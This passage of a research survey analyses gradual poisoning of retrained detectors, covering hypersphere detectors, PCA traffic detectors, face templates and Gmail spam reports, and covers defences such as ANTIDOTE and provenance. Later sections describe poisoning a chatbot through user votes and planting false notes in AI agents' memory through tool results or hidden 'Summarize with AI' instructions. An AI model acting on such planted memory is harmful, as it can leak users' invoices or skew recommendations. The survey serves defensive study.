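If the login requires both a password and the model's approval, an impostor still needs the password after the model goes offline. Suppose the password alone stops nine impostors in ten. In the login example, the operator then loses at most 500 a month by switching off the model, instead of 5,000, and the attacker has less to gain. But the model's benefit also falls to a tenth, which lowers the break-even false positive rate from 9.5% to 0.95%, so fewer false positives are enough to justify switching it off. This assumes that the two checks fail independently. An attacker who has already stolen the passwords faces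 no further obstacle once the model is off.

The argument no longer holds if either check is enough, as on a phone that opens with a face or a passcode. A user whose face the phone rejects can type the passcode, so a false positive delays the user by a few seconds. Switching off face recognition leaves the passcode as the only way in, which makes the phone less convenient for its owner and slightly harder for an impostor to break into. An attacker might still benefit a little if the owner has to type the passcode more often where other people can watch.

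### Restoring a clean model

If poisoning makes the model unusable, the operator can restore an earlier version with the old decision boundary, so the attacker gains only the time this takes. In the login example, with ten impostors spread evenly over a month, three days without the model would cost the operator about 500. An attacker who caused the shutdown can have all ten ready for those three days, which would cost the operator 5,000.

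The operator also has to know when the poisoning began. A copy saved after that date contains some of the damage, and retraining a clean copy on the old data would bring the damage back. Inclusive poisoning makes the date hard to find because the legitimate transmitter never stops working. Returning to a much older copy creates other problems, because it lacks people and devices that registered later, and fingerprints drift. In the ship experiment by Abdul Razak and colleagues, drift alone raised false alarms to 20.9%. At that rate, the gate in the login example would work better with no model than with an old clean one.

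Even a good restored copy is open to the same attack unless the operator changes how it updates. Smailes and colleagues suggest that operators trigger updates of the reference messages by hand within a set period, or choose each new reference at random from a transmitter's most recent messages. Either change stops the attacker from controlling which message becomes the next reference, so the attacker has to keep up the attack for much longer. Restoring an old model does not help against jamming, because the attacker never changed the model.

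### Switching off part of the model

An operator may be able to switch the model off only where it is under attack. Suppose an attack in the login example affects only one office, which accounts for 1,000 of the 10,000 logins and a tenth of the impostors. The model wrongly rejects half of that office's logins and 1% of everyone else's. Leaving it on everywhere costs 3,200 a month. Switching it off for that office alone reduces the cost to 1,175, as long as the office's share of impostors stays at a tenth.

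But the attacker chose the office and can send all ten impostors there. That would raise the total to 5,450, more than the operator would have paid by leaving the model on. A partial shutdown saves money only while impostors don't know where the model is off or can't take advantage of it.

Another option is to keep the model running but stop using it to reject messages. Smailes and colleagues propose this for satellites, where operators could use fingerprints for monitoring and for investigating attacks afterwards. False positives would then take up an analyst's time but would no longer block legitimate messages, so an attacker would find it much harder to force a complete shutdown. However, forged messages would get through, and the operator would learn of them only if somebody examined the alerts. An attacker who kept jamming could hide those alerts among thousands of false ones.

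## How much time and data does gradual poisoning need?

The time and data that gradual poisoning needs depend on how often the detector retrains, how long it keeps old data, and what share of the new data comes from the attacker. Researchers have worked this out exactly for one very simple detector. The number of attack points needed grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to move the detector if it keeps all its data, but only in proportion to that distance if it forgets old data. If legitimate data keep arriving alongside the attacker's, there may be a limit to how far the attacker can expect to move the detector, however long the attack lasts.

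### Why one large batch is not enough

The detector that Barreno and colleagues analysed in 2006 treats each input as a point in space. It draws a sphere of fixed radius r around the mean of its training data, accepts points inside the sphere and flags those outside. At each retraining, it adds the newly accepted points to the training set, keeps all the old ones and recalculates the mean.

The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular input, which lies a distance D outside the sphere. The centre of the sphere therefore has to move a distance D towards that input. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, the features and the current centre, and supplies all the new data once the attack begins. If this attacker needs at least a certain amount of time and data, so does any weaker one.

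The best place for attack points is the edge of the sphere, on the line from the centre to the target. The detector would discard a point further out, and a point further in would pull the mean less. Suppose the training set has n points with mean c, and the attacker adds k points at that edge. If u is an arrow of length 1 pointing towards the target, the new mean is

$$\frac{nc + k(c + ru)}{n+k} = c + r\,\frac{k}{n+k}\,u$$

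The fraction k/(n + k) is always less than 1, so one retraining moves the centre by less than r. With 1,000 old points, adding 1,000 at the edge moves the centre by half a radius, and adding a million moves it by 0.999 of a radius. The edge moves with the centre, so the attacker can place the next batch further out. A shift of D therefore takes more than D/r retrainings, however many points the attacker adds.

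### How to spread the points

Let $N_t$ be the size of the training set after retraining t, with $N_0 = n$. Adding up the movements over T retrainings gives

$$\frac{D}{r} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{N_t - N_{t-1}}{N_t} = T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{N_{t-1}}{N_t}$$

To move the centre as far as possible, the attacker has to make the last sum small. If the attacker has M points in total, the ratios in that sum always multiply to n/(n + M). Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, so the training set should grow by the same factor at every retraining. Solving for M gives

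$$M = n\left[\left(1 - \frac{D}{rT}\right)^{-T} - 1\right]$$

The table shows the result for n = 1,000 and D = 2r, with no new legitimate data.

| Retrainings | Growth of the training set at each one | Attack points needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | Impossible |
| 3 | 3 times | 26,000 |
| 4 | 2 times | 15,000 |
| 10 | 1.25 times | About 8,300 |
| 100 | About 1.02 times | About 6,500 |
| No limit | – | About 6,400 |

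With three retrainings, the attacker sends 2,000 points, then 6,000, then 18,000. Each batch moves the sphere's centre by two-thirds of a radius, for a total of two radii. Three equal batches with the same total number of points would move it only 1.69 radii because, as Barreno and colleagues explain, points placed early make the sphere harder to move later.

The last row comes from letting T grow without limit, when M approaches

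$$n\left(e^{D/r} - 1\right)$$

An attacker who spreads the poisoning over more retrainings needs to add fewer points, but most of the reduction comes early. Going from three retrainings to ten saves about 17,700 points, while going beyond ten saves fewer than 2,000 more. To reach the minimum, the attacker would have to add one point at a time over roughly 6,400 retrainings.

The attacker may also be unable to send so much at once. If the attacker can send at most 1,000 points per retraining, and sends that many each time, moving the centre two radii takes ten retrainings, which could mean ten days or ten months.

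### Checking the formula against the published versions

Barreno and colleagues give a formula for a limited number of retrainings only for a detector with no initial data. In that case the first attack points move the centre a full radius, however few there are, and the minimum is

$$M \geq \left(\frac{T-1}{T - D/r}\right)^{T-1}$$

For a shift of two radii over three retrainings, this gives four points instead of 26,000. Nearly all the protection in the worked example therefore comes from the 1,000 legitimate points the detector already has. For a detector with initial data, the limit is n(e^(D/r) − 1), which agrees with the last row of the table.

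The formula behind the other rows appears in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), a dissertation by Nelson, who co-wrote the paper. Nelson derives the same schedule of constant growth and shows that the problem is equivalent to stacking T blocks so that they reach as far as possible over the edge of a cliff. He describes D as measured in radii, but his formula divides D by the radius again, so D in the formula has to be read as an ordinary distance.

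These results set a minimum duration for the attack but no maximum, because the model includes no penalty for waiting. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to the design of virus and intrusion detectors, but presents the sphere as a theoretical basis for understanding such attacks.

Nelson calls the exponential data requirement a positive result because it makes this detector hard to move over large distances. The drawback, he notes, is that the detector also adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes. If it has collected a million points instead of 1,000, shifting it by a given distance takes a thousand times as much data, whether that data comes from an attacker or from a change in legitimate behaviour.

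A smaller sphere is also harder to move, because each step is at most one radius. If the defender in the example halves the radius, the target is six new radii from the centre instead of three old ones, which puts it five new radii outside the sphere. The minimum then rises from about 6,400 points to about 147,000. But the smaller sphere will reject more legitimate inputs.

### What happens when the detector forgets

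A detector that has to follow changing behaviour usually discards old data. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a version that keeps the equivalent of n points and updates its centre after every accepted point. The simplest way to forget is the *average-out* rule, which removes a point's worth of weight at the current mean whenever a new point x arrives:

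$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

An attack point at the edge is a distance r from the centre, so it moves the centre by r/n. The next point moves it by the same amount, because the training set hasn't grown. A shift of D therefore takes nD/r points. This result assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data and always knows where the centre is, and that the radius stays fixed.

| Shift in radii | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed under average-out |
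|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 221 | 200 |
| 1 | About 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | About 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | About 147,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | About 22 million | 10,000 |

Both columns start from 1,000 points, and the middle one assumes unlimited retrainings. The difference between them is very large for distant targets but small for near ones. The real exploits in Kloft and Laskov's tests lay less than 0.2 radii outside the sphere, where the attacker would need only about a tenth more points if the learner kept all its data.

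Other ways of forgetting do not restore the exponential growth in the number of attack points needed. If the detector removes a random point each time, the average shift is the same as under average-out. Kloft and Laskov say that removing the oldest point can be handled similarly, but this rule helps the attacker somewhat more than average-out does, because it discards the legitimate points around the original centre instead of points at the current mean. In the worked example, a shift of two radii would then take about 1,160 attack points instead of 2,000.

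A more promising idea is to remove the stored point nearest to the new one. New attack points would then mostly replace earlier attack points, and the older data would stay varied. The attacker's best response is to divide the space into regions, one for each stored point, made up of the positions closer to that point than to any other. The attacker finds the position in each region that would move the centre furthest, then uses the best of these.

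Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack with 100 initial points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and 500 attack points, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions. The centre moved at a roughly constant rate in every case. In two dimensions, the total shift was comparable to that of a detector that keeps every point. In high dimensions, the centre moved faster than under average-out. The high-dimensional result matters because security systems commonly use hundreds of features or more.

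### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

An attacker rarely controls everything a detector sees. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analysed an attacker who supplies a fraction ν of the new points while legitimate users supply the rest. Under the average-out rule, each attack point still moves the centre forward by r/n. A legitimate point lies, on average, at the original centre. If the centre has already moved a distance s, a legitimate point therefore pulls it back by s/n on average. The expected movement per new point is

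$$\frac{\nu r - (1-\nu)s}{n}$$

The further the centre moves, the harder the legitimate points pull it back. Their pull balances the attacker's push when the shift s equals rν/(1 − ν), and the average shift never exceeds that distance.

| Attacker's share of new data | Largest average shift in radii |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 67% | 2 |
| 80% | 4 |

In the worked example, the attacker would need more than two-thirds of the new data to reach the target in a finite time on average. In general, the share has to be at least d/(1 + d), where d is the required shift in radii. This has the same form as Kearns and Li's limit on learning from poisoned examples, for a similar reason, since the attacker's points have to balance the legitimate ones. (Kloft and Laskov state the condition for failure with its inequality reversed. The attack fails, on average,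 when the required shift is *larger* than ν/(1 − ν).)

They also calculated how quickly the centre approaches the limit. After i new points, counting both kinds, the average shift in radii is

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^i\right]$$

An attacker who supplies 5% of the new points gets about 94% of the possible shift by the time 3n new points have arrived, where n is the number of points the detector keeps. For a detector that keeps 1,000 points, that is 3,000 new points, 150 of them from the attacker. Continuing the attack for another year would add almost nothing to the average shift. In a simulation with a window of 100,000 points and the same 5% share, the centre closely followed the predicted curve over 500,000 updates.

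This result requires stricter conditions than the earlier ones. The attacker's share must stay constant. Legitimate points must come independently from a fixed distribution whose mean is the original centre and which produces no points outside the original sphere. The detector must also accept every legitimate point, even those the sphere has moved away from.

The limit also applies to the average position of the centre, which fluctuates as new points arrive. The fluctuations disappear only for very large n. With n = 1,000 and a 5% share, Kloft and Laskov's formula gives an upper bound of 0.024 radii on the long-run standard deviation, around an average shift of 0.053 radii. The true standard deviation may be much smaller, but an attacker who can see the centre might still gain by waiting for a favourable fluctuation.

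### When the sphere leaves legitimate users outside

The least realistic of these conditions is that the detector accepts every legitimate point. If the centre has moved by two radii, the new sphere only touches the old one, so the detector rejects almost all the original traffic. An attack intended to admit one malicious input would then also deny service to legitimate users, and the operator might switch the detector off before the attacker sends that input.

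The attack also speeds up when the detector rejects legitimate points, because the detector no longer trains on those points and they stop pulling the centre back. If the detector rejects all of them, only the attacker's points are left, and the centre moves as fast as if the attacker had supplied all the data.

Kloft and Laskov therefore propose using the false positive rate as a measure of the attack's progress. If it exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to a safe state. The average shift then cannot exceed

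$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

radii. For an attacker with a 5% share, the bound is 0.058 radii when α is 0.5%, and 0.063 when α is 1%, not much more than the 0.053 in the simpler model. If the operator tolerates 10% false positives, the bound rises to 0.17. The proof requires legitimate data to be symmetric around the original centre along the direction of the attack.

It also assumes that the operator knows the false positive rate. In practice the operator has to estimate it, and Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until the estimate is reliable. They warn that a very low limit would suspend updates almost permanently. An attacker could cause just enough false positives to stop the detector from updating, so that it becomes less accurate as genuine behaviour changes.

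### Retraining frequency, memory and share

If a detector keeps all its training data, the number of retrainings an attack needs determines its minimum duration. A shift of two radii needs at least three retrainings, which take at least three days if the detector retrains daily and three months if it retrains monthly. With less frequent retraining, an attacker with a deadline also needs more poisoned data, but the detector takes longer to adapt to legitimate changes.

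Forgetting old training data weakens this protection. A detector that replaces its entire training set at each retraining can move a full radius each time, so in the worked example two retrainings with 1,000 attack points each are enough. The satellite fingerprinting model that Smailes and colleagues attacked is a more extreme case, because a single poisoned message can move its stored reference by almost the whole acceptance distance.

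A longer memory slows the attacker but doesn't reduce the eventual shift if legitimate data keep arriving. Barreno and colleagues suggested extending their model to include such data. Under Kloft and Laskov's assumptions, a detector that keeps everything has the same limit of ν/(1 − ν) radii as one that forgets, because the pull of the attacker's points and the pull of the legitimate points balance at the same distance. If the detector starts with 1,000 points and 5% of new points come from the attacker, reaching 94% of the limit takes about 19,000 new points in total, compared with 3,000 for a detector that forgets.

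The attacker's share of the data determines the limit, but that share may change from hour to hour. Suppose an attacker always sends 100 points an hour, while legitimate users send 1,900 an hour by day and 100 at night. The attacker's share rises from 5% by day to 50% at night, which raises the limit from 0.053 radii to 1. Over eight night hours, a detector that stores 1,000 points would move about 0.55 radii on average, while one that stores 100,000 would move less than 0.01. An attacker can therefore gain more from a few quiet hours when the detector stores fewer points. Kloft and Laskov mention a large window as a compromise, since it slows the attack but still lets the detector adapt.

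### Which assumptions fail in practice

Some of the assumptions make the attacker stronger than a real one would be. Attackers often can't put a point exactly where they want it. A network request has to be a valid sequence of bytes, and there may be no valid request with the ideal combination of features. Kloft and Laskov extend their results to detectors whose boundaries have more complicated shapes, where placing points can be even harder. The assumption that the attacker knows the centre is more realistic, since someone who can watch the same traffic as the detector can estimate it.

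Other assumptions favour the defender. Every result for a detector with initial data assumes those data are clean, and the limits for an attacker with a partial share also assume that legitimate behaviour stays the same. Real behaviour drifts, and if legitimate traffic moves towards the target, the attacker has less distance to cover. An attacker with a 5% share normally cannot, on average, reach a target 0.1 radii outside the sphere, but can do so once the average legitimate input has moved 0.05 radii towards it.

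The radius may also change. Kloft and Laskov keep it fixed because operators usually set it by hand, but they warn that attackers could poison the radius too if the detector learned it. An attacker who could enlarge the sphere might not need to move the centre.

Many classifiers also have no single centre to move. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated approximate upper limits on the damage from poisoning for a broader family of learners that remove outliers and then fit a model to the remaining data. They paired each limit with an attack that nearly reaches it, which shows defenders how much of that damage an attacker could actually cause. However, the limits apply to the model's errors after training on a poisoned data set, and do not include a number of retrainings comparable to D/r.

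## Has gradual poisoning worked on real systems?

Gradual poisoning has worked in experiments on network traffic and face recognition, and related attacks have worked on language models. Google and Microsoft have also described attempts on services in everyday use, but they give figures only for the attempts and not for how many succeeded.

### Poisoning a traffic detector over several weeks

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested the Boiling Frog attack, in which an attacker sends growing amounts of extra traffic, called chaff, along a route before flooding it. Their detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which traffic varies most. It treated variation along those directions as normal and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic fell outside them. The test data came from Abilene, an American research network with 54 links, where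 four directions accounted for most of the variation.

The attacker wants traffic swings on the chosen route to become part of the normal variation. Constant chaff would not help, because PCA subtracts the average first. The attacker therefore adds chaff only when traffic is already high. If y is the current volume where the chaff enters and α is usually the average volume, the amount added is

$$c = \left(\max\{0,\; y - \alpha\}\right)^{\theta}$$

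The exponent θ sets the strength of the attack. In the gradual version, the attacker raises θ after each weekly retraining.

The researchers first tried a single week of poisoning on real Abilene traffic, then simulated floods on all 144 routes at every five-minute interval of the following week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. With an increase of about 18%, it missed half. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), a two-page summary of earlier results, adds that giving the detector more principal components did not protect it.

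In the gradual attack, traffic on the affected links grew by a fixed percentage each week. With 5% growth, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks, and with 15% growth it missed more than 70%. At growth rates of 1% to 5%, it flagged and discarded only about 5% of the chaff each week. At 15% it flagged much more at first, but after a month it had been trained on so much chaff that the share it flagged also fell to about 5%.

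The advantage of the gradual attack is that traffic never jumps by more than 5% from one week to the next, but over three weeks it would send more chaff in total than the sudden attack. Rubinstein and colleagues present it as needing far less chaff, comparing 5% with 18%. The 5% is a weekly growth rate, however, and three weeks of such growth leave traffic about 16% above its original level.

The gradual attack also ran on simulated traffic. The researchers fitted a model to one week of Abilene data and generated many weeks with the same statistical properties, because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector often worked poorly even without an attack. They argue that if PCA fails on such well-behaved data, it should also be vulnerable in more realistic conditions. That is plausible, but on a real network the attacker would face a detector that was already unreliable,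 and the attack might take a quite different number of weeks.

### How ANTIDOTE changes the result

PCA is easy to poison because it finds the directions in which the data has the most variance, and a few extreme values can increase variance enormously. The paper's defence, also called ANTIDOTE, instead looks for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If the 5 becomes 100, the standard deviation rises to about 44, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alarm threshold.

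Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original detector. After one week of chaff, it missed about half as many floods as the original. Against gradual poisoning with 1% or 2% weekly growth, ANTIDOTE still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. The original missed more than half at 2% growth.

Increasing the chaff faster worked for only a few weeks. The growing chaff stood out more from the traffic ANTIDOTE had learned, so ANTIDOTE discarded more of it before the next retraining and the share of missed floods fell again. An attacker therefore has to choose between a slow attack that achieves little and a fast one that soon stops working. However, the researchers had designed their chaff to fool PCA, and an attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE might find a better attack against it.

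### How an attacker can bridge two faces

Face recognition systems that update themselves, as Face ID does, give an attacker a similar opportunity to poison the template, which is the stored set of measurements of the owner's face. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, studied an attacker who wants to end up in the template alongside the owner. The attacker knows the neural network that measures faces, has one photograph of the victim, and can stand in front of the camera, but can't see the stored template. The attack uses glasses with coloured patterns on the frames:

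1. The attacker computes a series of patterns. The first barely affects how the network measures the attacker's face, and each later one moves the measurement closer to the victim's.
2. The attacker puts on a pattern strong enough for the system to accept the face as the victim's. The system adds the new measurement to the template.
3. The system now accepts faces slightly more like the attacker's, so a weaker pattern is enough for the next attempt. If the system rejects an attempt, the attacker switches to a stronger pattern.
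4. The attacker repeats this until the system accepts the attacker's face without glasses.

The first accepted attempt already lets the attacker in. Poisoning makes that access permanent, so the attacker no longer needs the glasses.

To guess which pattern the system will accept, the attacker practises on other people's photographs. The system accepted at least 79% of the attempts chosen this way. Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, starting with ten measurements of each victim. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's photographs without glasses. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on FaceNet, one of three networks.

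| What the system compares a new face with | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the template | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| The average, with recent measurements counting more | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| The nearest measurement in the template | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| The nearest, with recent measurements counting more | 86% | 97% | 97% |

The average takes longest to poison because each new measurement is only one among many, as with the detectors in the previous section that keep all their data. A system that uses the nearest measurement lacks this protection, because once it has stored one face between the attacker's and the victim's, it accepts anything close to that face. The other two networks showed the same pattern.

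The attack was much weaker when the attacker had to practise on a different network from the one the system used. Between 5% and 30% of these attacks succeeded within ten attempts, depending on the two networks. They usually failed because the glasses never produced a face the system would accept.

The attack barely changed how the system treated the victim, because the system kept all the old measurements. In earlier experiments by Biggio's group, the system started with five measurements and discarded old ones as new ones arrived. It rejected the real user more than 40% of the time after five poisoned updates and more than 90% after ten. The victim of that attack would soon notice and register again. This difference resembles the one between inclusive and exclusive poisoning of a satellite's stored references.

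These results apply to research models, and Lovisotto and colleagues digitally added the glasses to photographs instead of printing and wearing them. They acknowledge that poisoning requires finer control over the measurement than fooling a camera does. They modelled the updates partly on Apple's Face ID. Their system keeps every accepted measurement indefinitely, but Face ID limits the reuse of a new one, which could force an attacker to start again.

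### Detecting a consistent direction

Lovisotto and colleagues also proposed a way to detect the attack. Poisoned measurements all pull the template towards the attacker's face, whereas ordinary variation should push it in many directions. For each update, their detector takes the arrow between the template's average and the new measurement. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the arrows for two consecutive updates, it calculates

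$$\cos\theta = \frac{\Delta_1 \cdot \Delta_2}{\|\Delta_1\|\,\|\Delta_2\|}$$

A value near 1 means both updates point the same way. If the value is too high, the system removes the suspicious measurements from the template.

The researchers compared poisoned updates with more than a million legitimate ones, including changes in age, pose, facial hair and glasses. The detector's equal error rate was between 5.4% and 7.9%, depending on the network. It was as high as 14.6% for people who wore glasses or sunglasses, because eyewear, like poisoning, changes the measurement in a consistent direction. The detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second attempt, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's photographs without glasses.

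That last figure comes from a system that compares faces with the average. If the system instead uses the nearest measurement and gives more weight to recent ones, a single attempt succeeds for 86% to 98% of pairs, so a detector that needs two updates may be too late. The poisoned sequences in the test also contained only the attacker's updates. On a real phone, the owner's updates would fall between the attacker's, and a detector that compares consecutive updates could then miss the pattern.

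Two older defences have trouble with this attack. Kloft and Laskov's limit on false positives would rarely take effect, since the owner can still log in. A phone also has no separate set of its owner's face images for measuring the false-positive rate. Biggio's group suggested restoring the old average when several updates quickly move it outside a fixed sphere, but Lovisotto and colleagues object that growing a beard could also move it that way.

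### Mass false reports to Gmail

The clearest account of attempts to poison a deployed classifier comes from Google. Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder is not spam, and the filter learns from these reports. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

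Bursztein does not say that any of these attempts changed what Gmail let through. The attempts were also large enough to notice, so they are evidence that attackers try to poison retraining, but not that attackers do it gradually. A patient attacker who sent a few false reports a day from many accounts would be much less likely to be counted. The lack of documented successes is therefore only weak evidence that slow attacks fail.

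### Why each step can look harmless

As one defence, Bursztein recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one before release, for example by running both on the same traffic. This should catch a sudden change, but a gradual attack can pass every comparison. Suppose an operator rejects any new spam filter that disagrees with the last one on more than 1% of test emails. An attacker who changes the filter's answer on a different 0.5% each week stays within the limit, yet after 20 weeks the filter disagrees with the original on 10%.

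The traffic detector had the same weakness. Traffic that grows 2% a week is about 22% above its original level after ten weeks. But the detector compared each week's chaff with what it had learned from the week before, so the chaff never looked much more unusual than it had at the start.

Comparing the new model with a trusted one from 20 weeks ago would reveal the whole change, but legitimate changes accumulate too. On a network as changeable as Abilene, the two models would differ even without an attack, and somebody would have to work out why. An operator could compare the new model with a recent one to catch sudden changes, and with the old one to decide when to look more closely.

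Bursztein also recommends testing each new classifier on a fixed set of known attacks and normal content, which he calls a golden dataset. The classifier must handle these examples correctly before release. Because the examples stay the same, the test can catch a large change built up from many small ones, but only if the change affects those examples. An attacker who wants one unusual message to get through may never affect any of them. RONI's quiz has the same weakness. The examples also become outdated, and an operator who replaces them with recent inputs labelled by the current model may copy a poisoned model's mistakes into the test.

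Other defences limit what reaches the training set. Bursztein advises against letting a small group of users or internet addresses supply a large share of the data. An operator can cap the number of examples each user contributes, or give less weight to each further report from the same person. Under Kloft and Laskov's assumptions, the attacker's share of the data determines how far a detector can eventually move. A cap therefore limits the final damage, while a limit on each step may only delay it. Attackers can respond by using more accounts, which Bursztein notes are already sold on black markets.

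Such caps require a record of where each example came from, known as its provenance. After an attack, the operator can also use this record to remove everything a malicious account contributed and retrain. Delaying the use of new data makes this cleanup easier. If reports wait a month before entering the training set, an operator who identifies a fake account within that month can delete its reports before any model has learned from them. However, the delay also means the filter learns about new spam a month late.

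### Poisoning a language model through votes

Some chatbot providers ask users to vote answers up or down and later retrain their models on the votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user can poison a model through these votes, without writing the answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two answers, one true and one false, then votes for the false one whenever it appears. A vote changes the model little if it was already certain to give one answer, so the attack works best when the prompt makes both answers about equally likely.

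The researchers retrained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 votes, 200 of them poisoned. They then tested it without the coin flip.

| False content | Chosen from two options before the attack | Chosen from two options after it | When the model writes its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | No effect at this amount |
| Fake financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No effect at this amount |
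| Insecure program code | Not given | 53% | 60% |

The last column is closest to ordinary use. The attack taught the model to choose insecure code, which it already knew how to write, but hardly taught it new facts. In a preliminary test, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time when writing freely, but 5,000 of the 10,000 votes were poisoned, and few attackers could supply half of a large provider's votes.

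Even when 100 poisoned votes were diluted among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes mostly concern other things and don't counteract them. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share. But a different training method produced poisoned answers in only 11% of the two-option questions and 5% of the free answers. The researchers call these effects comparable, although they are clearly much weaker.

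Each experiment trained the model on one batch of votes, so the experiments show that votes can poison a model but don't test a campaign spread over many updates. A provider that looked for hundreds of requests to flip a coin about the same subject might also find them easily. For web text, neither Souly and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues tested whether small amounts of poison build up as a developer collects new text for one model after another.

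### Stored memory persists without retraining

Many AI agents store notes about their users and past tasks, and look them up in later conversations. If an attacker gets a false note into this memory, the note can influence the agent for months without anyone retraining the model. For example, an attacker might send an email falsely saying that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but if the agent stores the claim as a preference, it might leak every later invoice as well.

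In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested how long such an attack lasts. They gave agents 155 series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with 3 to 60 separate sessions in each. The attacker added text only once, to a single result from one of the agent's tools, such as an email it read. In some series, the agent had already stored an average of 48 harmless conversations, which could have crowded out the poison.

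All five memory systems in the study were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. When the researchers had another language model adapt the planted text to each memory system, attack success rose by between about 2% and 31%. They distinguish two ways the poison lasts. In *persistence*, the agent keeps finding the original note. In *propagation*, the agent acts on the note and records what it did, which creates new notes that contain the poison. The attack can therefore spread gradually even though the attacker acted only once.

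*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that an earlier attack of this kind worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which a memory system could prevent by removing duplicates. The attack in *MemoryDojo* uses a single insertion, so there are no duplicates to remove.

Commercial assistants are vulnerable too. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that text in outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models store invented facts about a user, which could affect answers after the original text was gone. Microsoft (2026) found that companies had tried to exploit this with website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" that also sent hidden instructions to the visitor's assistant, such as to remember the company as a trusted source. It counted more than 50 different instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. This is good evidence that attempts to manipulate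 assistants' memory are common, but the count doesn't show how many assistants stored the instructions or changed their recommendations.

One defence is to check each note before storing it. *MemPoison* (2026) found that such checks were much less effective when attackers did more than write an openly false or harmful note. As Yang and colleagues describe that work, some notes passed the check because they became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together, or when a later event triggered them. Comparing each model only with the last one has a similar weakness, because no single check examines the combination that causes the harm. *Hidden in Memory* found that defences based on telling the model to be careful gave inconsistent results across models and against attackers who adapted to them, so they are not a dependable substitute.

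Storing and retrieving less would reduce the risk, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that extensive use of memory both exposes agents to poisoning and helps them with long tasks. Labelling each note with its source, such as the user or an email, may be a better compromise, because the agent could then ask for confirmation before treating a stranger's text as the user's preference. The agent would have to keep the label whenever it summarises or rewrites the note. Otherwise, an operator who deletes the original may leave behind copies that look like the agent's own experience.

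## How does finding a boundary at test time differ from poisoning at training time?

Poisoning changes the model or what a system has stored, while finding the decision boundary at test time only gives the attacker information. Suppose a gate gives each attempt a risk score between 0 and 100 and admits anyone who scores below a secret threshold of 37.25. An attacker who can choose the score of each attempt starts at 50, and the gate refuses. The threshold must lie between 0 and 50, so the attacker tries 25, and the gate admits the attempt. By trying the midpoint each time, the attacker halves the remaining range with every answer. After ten answers, the attacker knows that the threshold lies between about 37.21 and 37.30, without having changed it.

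After k answers, the range that could contain the threshold is $100/2^k$ wide, so 17 answers would narrow it to less than 0.001. An attacker who wanted to move the threshold would have to wait for the gate to retrain, and would need more data the farther they wanted to move it.

### Reverse engineering a classifier with many features

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs when a classifier uses many features instead of a single score. Their attacker starts with one input that the classifier labels malicious and one that it labels legitimate, and can ask for the label of any other input. The attacker also has an ideal input $x^a$, such as the most persuasive version of an advertisement, and loses something with every change to it. If changing feature i by one unit costs $a_i$, the cost of using input x instead is

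$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

The attacker wants the lowest-cost input that the classifier labels legitimate, and doesn't have to learn the rest of the boundary. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers learnable in this sense if some method always finds that input with a number of queries at most polynomial in the number of features and the lengths of the classifier's description and the two starting inputs. If the method only gets within a factor k of the lowest cost, the family is k-learnable.

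Their main result concerns linear classifiers, which label an input malicious if its weighted features add up to more than a threshold, like the spam filter in Biggio's example. When features can take any numerical value, the attack has four steps:

1. Start from the malicious input and change its features one at a time to match the legitimate one, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a weight other than zero.
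2. Halve the range of that feature repeatedly, as in the threshold example, to find an input very close to the boundary.
3. Move that feature one unit away from the boundary. Then change a second feature until the label flips back. The size of the change reveals the second feature's weight relative to the first. Do the same for every other feature.
4. Choose the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and change only that feature in the ideal input until the classifier accepts it.

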